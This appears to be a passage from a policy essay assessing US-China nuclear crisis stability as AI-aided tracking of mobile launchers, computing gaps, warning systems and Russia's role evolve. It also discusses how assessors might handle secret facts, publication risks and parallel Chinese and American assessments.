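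The gap may not last for ten years. China is building power stations fast enough to help narrow it (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*), but chips are a greater difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Epoch AI also reports that Huawei's first chips with a new stacked design are not due until 2030. Smuggled chips, which may provide a third of China's capacity, make any forecast less certain.

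A country's total computing power is also only a rough guide to how well it could search for nuclear forces. A program that recognises lorries in photographs needs far less computing power than a leading language model, and neither country would use all its chips for the search.

China's Central Military Commission, the body that controls its armed forces, would have to order several preparations before a launch. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes six alert stages. Designated base commanders do not receive authority to launch on a formal order until the fourth. These steps make an unauthorised launch unlikely in peacetime. But in a crisis China would have to move warheads out of storage and disperse its launchers, perhaps in view of American satellites.

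**Tolerance of risk.** Chinese officials have said privately that China might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Roberts also quotes a 2019 article by Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, who found that Chinese and American experts disagreed about whether governments could control escalation. They feared that China might try to deter the United States but provoke a larger American response. The two sides might also try to de-escalate at different times.

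### What each side fears

American leaders in 2031 would have little reason to doubt that most of their weapons would survive, and would worry more about losing satellites and command sites. Chinese leaders would have more reason to fear losing their weapons, and may also doubt that their equipment works. American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that did not open properly. According to the Bulletin, such scandals and the dismissal of senior officers may have made Xi Jinping less willing to hand over warheads in peacetime.

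The evidence on how China would respond to a warning is ambiguous. During an exercise in November 2021, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch. The published account did not make clear whether the unit was nuclear. According to the Bulletin, China is practising rapid launches, but this could just as well be preparation for dispersing and firing during a crisis as a sign of a policy of launching on warning.

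China's warning system is at least becoming fast enough to allow such a policy. According to a Pentagon report that Kristensen and Korda cite, its satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars would then probably confirm the attack.

The next step is to put the main developments in chronological order. The later entries are judgements about what may happen, and their dates could easily be wrong by several years.

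| Years | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | Connects existing missile defences and keeps its computing lead | Loads more silos and gains experience with its warning system |
| 2029–2032 | Photographs roads more often and searches the pictures with AI | Improves decoys and may reach 1,000 warheads |
| 2033–2036 | May put missile interceptors in orbit | May have quieter submarines and a longer record of reliable warning |

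Past delays are a good reason to estimate delivery dates as ranges. Kristensen and Korda report that the first American Columbia-class submarine is about 17 months late and that the next American silo missile is at least four years late.

The middle period looks the most dangerous. More frequent images and faster analysis make each other more effective. China would have many silo missiles that it could save only by launching them quickly, and its warning system would still be fairly new. By the mid-2030s, a larger force and better submarines might give Chinese leaders more confidence that they could wait. The Bulletin notes that a more capable arsenal could make them less likely to overreact, but it could also give them more ways to threaten others.

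In the imagined crisis, China disperses its launchers and moves warheads to them as a precaution. American officials see the movement but do not know which alert stage it represents. Meanwhile, American aircraft destroy several radars that help China defend its coast, some of which also confirm missile warnings. A satellite then reports a launch. If Chinese officers require confirmation from radar, they may have to wait until the missiles land, but without that rule a single faulty satellite could lead them to start a nuclear war.

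Players could test this part of the crisis by comparing games in which the radars survive with games in which they do not. Other games could leave the radars alone and tell the Chinese team that its launchers are easier to find. Assessors would then have some idea which change made players more willing to fire early.

The United States keeps an advantage in finding Chinese forces, but China offsets part of it with more weapons and faster launch procedures. Neither country gains a safe first strike. The chance of a mistaken or panicked nuclear launch probably rises until the early 2030s and may then fall.

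### The judgement that matters most

A rough calculation shows which estimates this result depends on. If 10 per cent of the warheads on China's mobile intercontinental launchers survive an American first strike, and orders and missile defences work as in the first version of the invented case, about 16 warheads would arrive. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Warheads that arrive |
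|---|---|
| Starting case | 16 |
| China has 60% more warheads on mobile launchers | 26 |
| The chance that orders arrive falls from 95% to 80% | 14 |
| The chance of penetrating defences falls from 90% to 75% | 13 |
| Half of the mobile force survives | 80 |
| Only 2% of the mobile force survives | 3 |

The estimate of how many dispersed launchers would survive matters far more than the others and is also among the least certain. An increase of 60 per cent would match the growth of China's whole arsenal from 620 warheads to 1,000, which has received much more public attention. The calculation leaves out submarines and silos, and a shared failure in the command system could reduce any of these figures to zero.

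Chinese leaders' beliefs about how many of their warheads would survive matter even more than the true number. If they expect dozens to get through, they can ignore a doubtful warning and wait for explosions before retaliating. Even if US sensors were the same, leaders who expected only three to get through might launch on warning, which would make a damaged radar or a false satellite signal much more dangerous.

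The computing gap affects the result less. Even if China closed it tomorrow, American submarines would still be hard to find, and American silos would still outnumber the pairs of warheads that China could aim at them. An assessor may therefore have a fairly accurate count of chips but know little about the danger.

Signs that Chinese leaders were becoming more fearful would include warheads moving to the silo fields in peacetime and more frequent launch-on-warning drills. On the American side, warning signs would include large purchases of sensors and weapons suited to tracking and striking mobile launchers deep inside China. If China began buying equipment to track particular submarines rather than to study the ocean, that would be a reason to review the American half of the assessment.

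### Adding Russia

An assessor who added Russia would have to study two more pairs of rivals and how each pair affects the others. Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads. With New START gone, it could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), or by about 1,000 warheads on Kristensen and Korda's figures. Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days.

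Suppose country A has 1,000 deployed warheads. When its rival, R, adds 300, A adds 300 to match and assigns them to its war plans against R. A third country, C, cannot see where A's warheads are aimed. It counts 1,300 where it used to count 1,000 and builds more of its own, even though A's planners may think nothing has changed for C. Both A and R then have a reason to respond. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The Aftermath*, expects the end of New START to encourage this kind of worst-case planning in Washington and Moscow.

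Schneider's article describes the American problem as the prospect of facing two nuclear "peers". China is still far from being a peer by the usual count of warheads. Even 1,500 warheads by 2035, a forecast that the Pentagon has dropped from its recent reports, would be less than half of the present American stockpile. But facing two opponents at once is a problem even without parity. The United States has to hold weapons back to deter Russia, which makes an American first strike on China less likely. The need to deter Russia also gives Washington a reason to build forces that make such a strike look more feasible to Beijing.

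A third power can also make a crisis more confusing. If an American warning satellite failed during the war over Taiwan, officials would have to consider whether China, Russia or an accident was responsible. They might put forces on alert against both countries, and Russia might respond to the alert even if it had nothing to do with the failure. A two-sided assessment should therefore include at least one version of the crisis in which the cause of an important event is unknown.

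### If the decisive facts are secret

The example depends most on how well the United States can track Chinese launchers, which outsiders do not know. An open assessment may therefore be wrong on this point.

Access to secrets has not always produced better forecasts. According to the Bulletin, the US Defense Intelligence Agency predicted in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 the agency predicted more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's 2020 estimate was in the low 200s. Open researchers now use satellite images, Chinese publications and military parades to check official claims. In 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had loaded more than 100 of its new silos. The Bulletin's researchers found no widespread loading in satellite images from several commercial companies, but noted that it could have happened between images.

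Open estimates also have a weakness, because researchers often repeat one another. Kristensen and Korda's figures for China match the Bulletin's, but they helped write the Bulletin's too, and both sets of figures draw on Pentagon reports. An assessor who counted them as separate confirmations would be too confident.

Assessors can deal with a missing fact by giving a result for each possibility. They might write that the pressure on China to launch early would be severe if American forces could track most of its launchers, and moderate if they could track only a few. American officials who know the secret fact could then pick the result that applies. Chinese officials would not know it, and would have to plan under much the same uncertainty as an assessor using public sources. The lack of secret information is therefore a stronger objection to an estimate of who would win than to an estimate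 of what a frightened government might do.

### If AI changes too quickly

If the capacity of the largest AI data centre keeps doubling every seven months, it will quadruple during an assessment that takes 14 months to write. The assessment's estimate of how much AI can help find launchers could be out of date by the time it is published.

Other parts of the assessment change slowly. China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 warheads in 2025. Silos do not move, and navies keep submarines for decades. Assessors can write these parts once and revisit the parts on AI every few months. They can also tie conclusions to a capability instead of a year, so that the conclusions remain useful if the capability arrives early. For example, they might say that the danger would increase once a program could track 80 per cent of the launchers in a realistic exercise for a week.

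Separating the fast and slow parts of an assessment can still fail. The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026, for example, turned the security of old communication links from a slow question into an urgent one. Assessors should reopen the whole assessment after such an event, even if no update is scheduled.

### If publication does harm

A published account of how a command system could fail might help an enemy attack it, and might also frighten the government that owns it into adopting a more dangerous posture. Probasco and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem. They left out references to the individual Chinese documents because the material was sensitive and no longer online, and invited readers with questions to contact them. Leaving out the references protects the sources but makes it harder for other researchers to check the quotations.

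The risk of publishing an assessment depends largely on how detailed it is. Military planners already know that radars serve both air defence and nuclear warning, and publishing this may persuade some of them to be more careful. The location of the one cable that connects those radars to a command centre would mainly help an attacker. Assessors could publish the method, the ranges and the kinds of failure, keep locations and technical flaws in a restricted annex, and let a few outside reviewers examine both.

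The choice is harder when American assessors discover a flaw in China's command network. From a competitive standpoint, they should keep it secret so that the United States can exploit it in a war. From the standpoint of shared risk, it may be better to leave the network alone or even find a way for China to repair it, since Chinese leaders who suddenly lost contact with their forces might think a nuclear attack had begun. No rule about publication can settle this. But if the assessors report both conclusions, officials who choose secrecy will at least know the risk they are taking.

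### Assessments by both rivals

Chinese and American researchers would reduce some of the uncertainty about beliefs by assessing the same crisis. In a partial precedent, Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. Xiao and colleagues report that each side published its own research, along with three reports on the meaning of AI terms. The political setting has also improved a little, because the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to begin official talks on AI.

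Joint research, which Qi recommends, would bring the two sides closest together, but a report that both had to approve might leave out their most important disagreements. Parallel assessments avoid this. Both teams would receive the same unclassified description of an invented crisis between two invented countries. Each would write down what its country would do at every stage and what it expected the other country to do. The teams would then exchange answers.

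Suppose the American team predicts that China would treat the loss of three coastal radars as part of the conventional war, but the Chinese team writes that China would raise its nuclear alert level. Neither team has revealed a real radar's location or a real war plan, but both have learned that American commanders might misunderstand the effect of such an attack.

Sun warns that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons makes transparency difficult in the near term. Participants could also give false answers to make their country look peaceful or resolute, and researchers close to a government may not feel free to contradict its official policy. A Chinese team, for example, might insist that its country would never use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. The exercise would be more informative if it focused on warnings, alerts and communication, where official policies leave more room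 for honest disagreement.

The results could help officials design the communication channel that Qi proposes for AI accidents. He wants officials to use it to find out whether a dangerous anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, and to leave blame until later. They would exchange a short list of facts, including when the anomaly began, what it affected and what they had done to contain it. If both teams found that the loss of a warning satellite was the most alarming event in their crisis, officials could agree in advance what they would tell each other when one failed. A Russian team could work through the same crisis separately, and its answers would show whether Moscow would need that message too.
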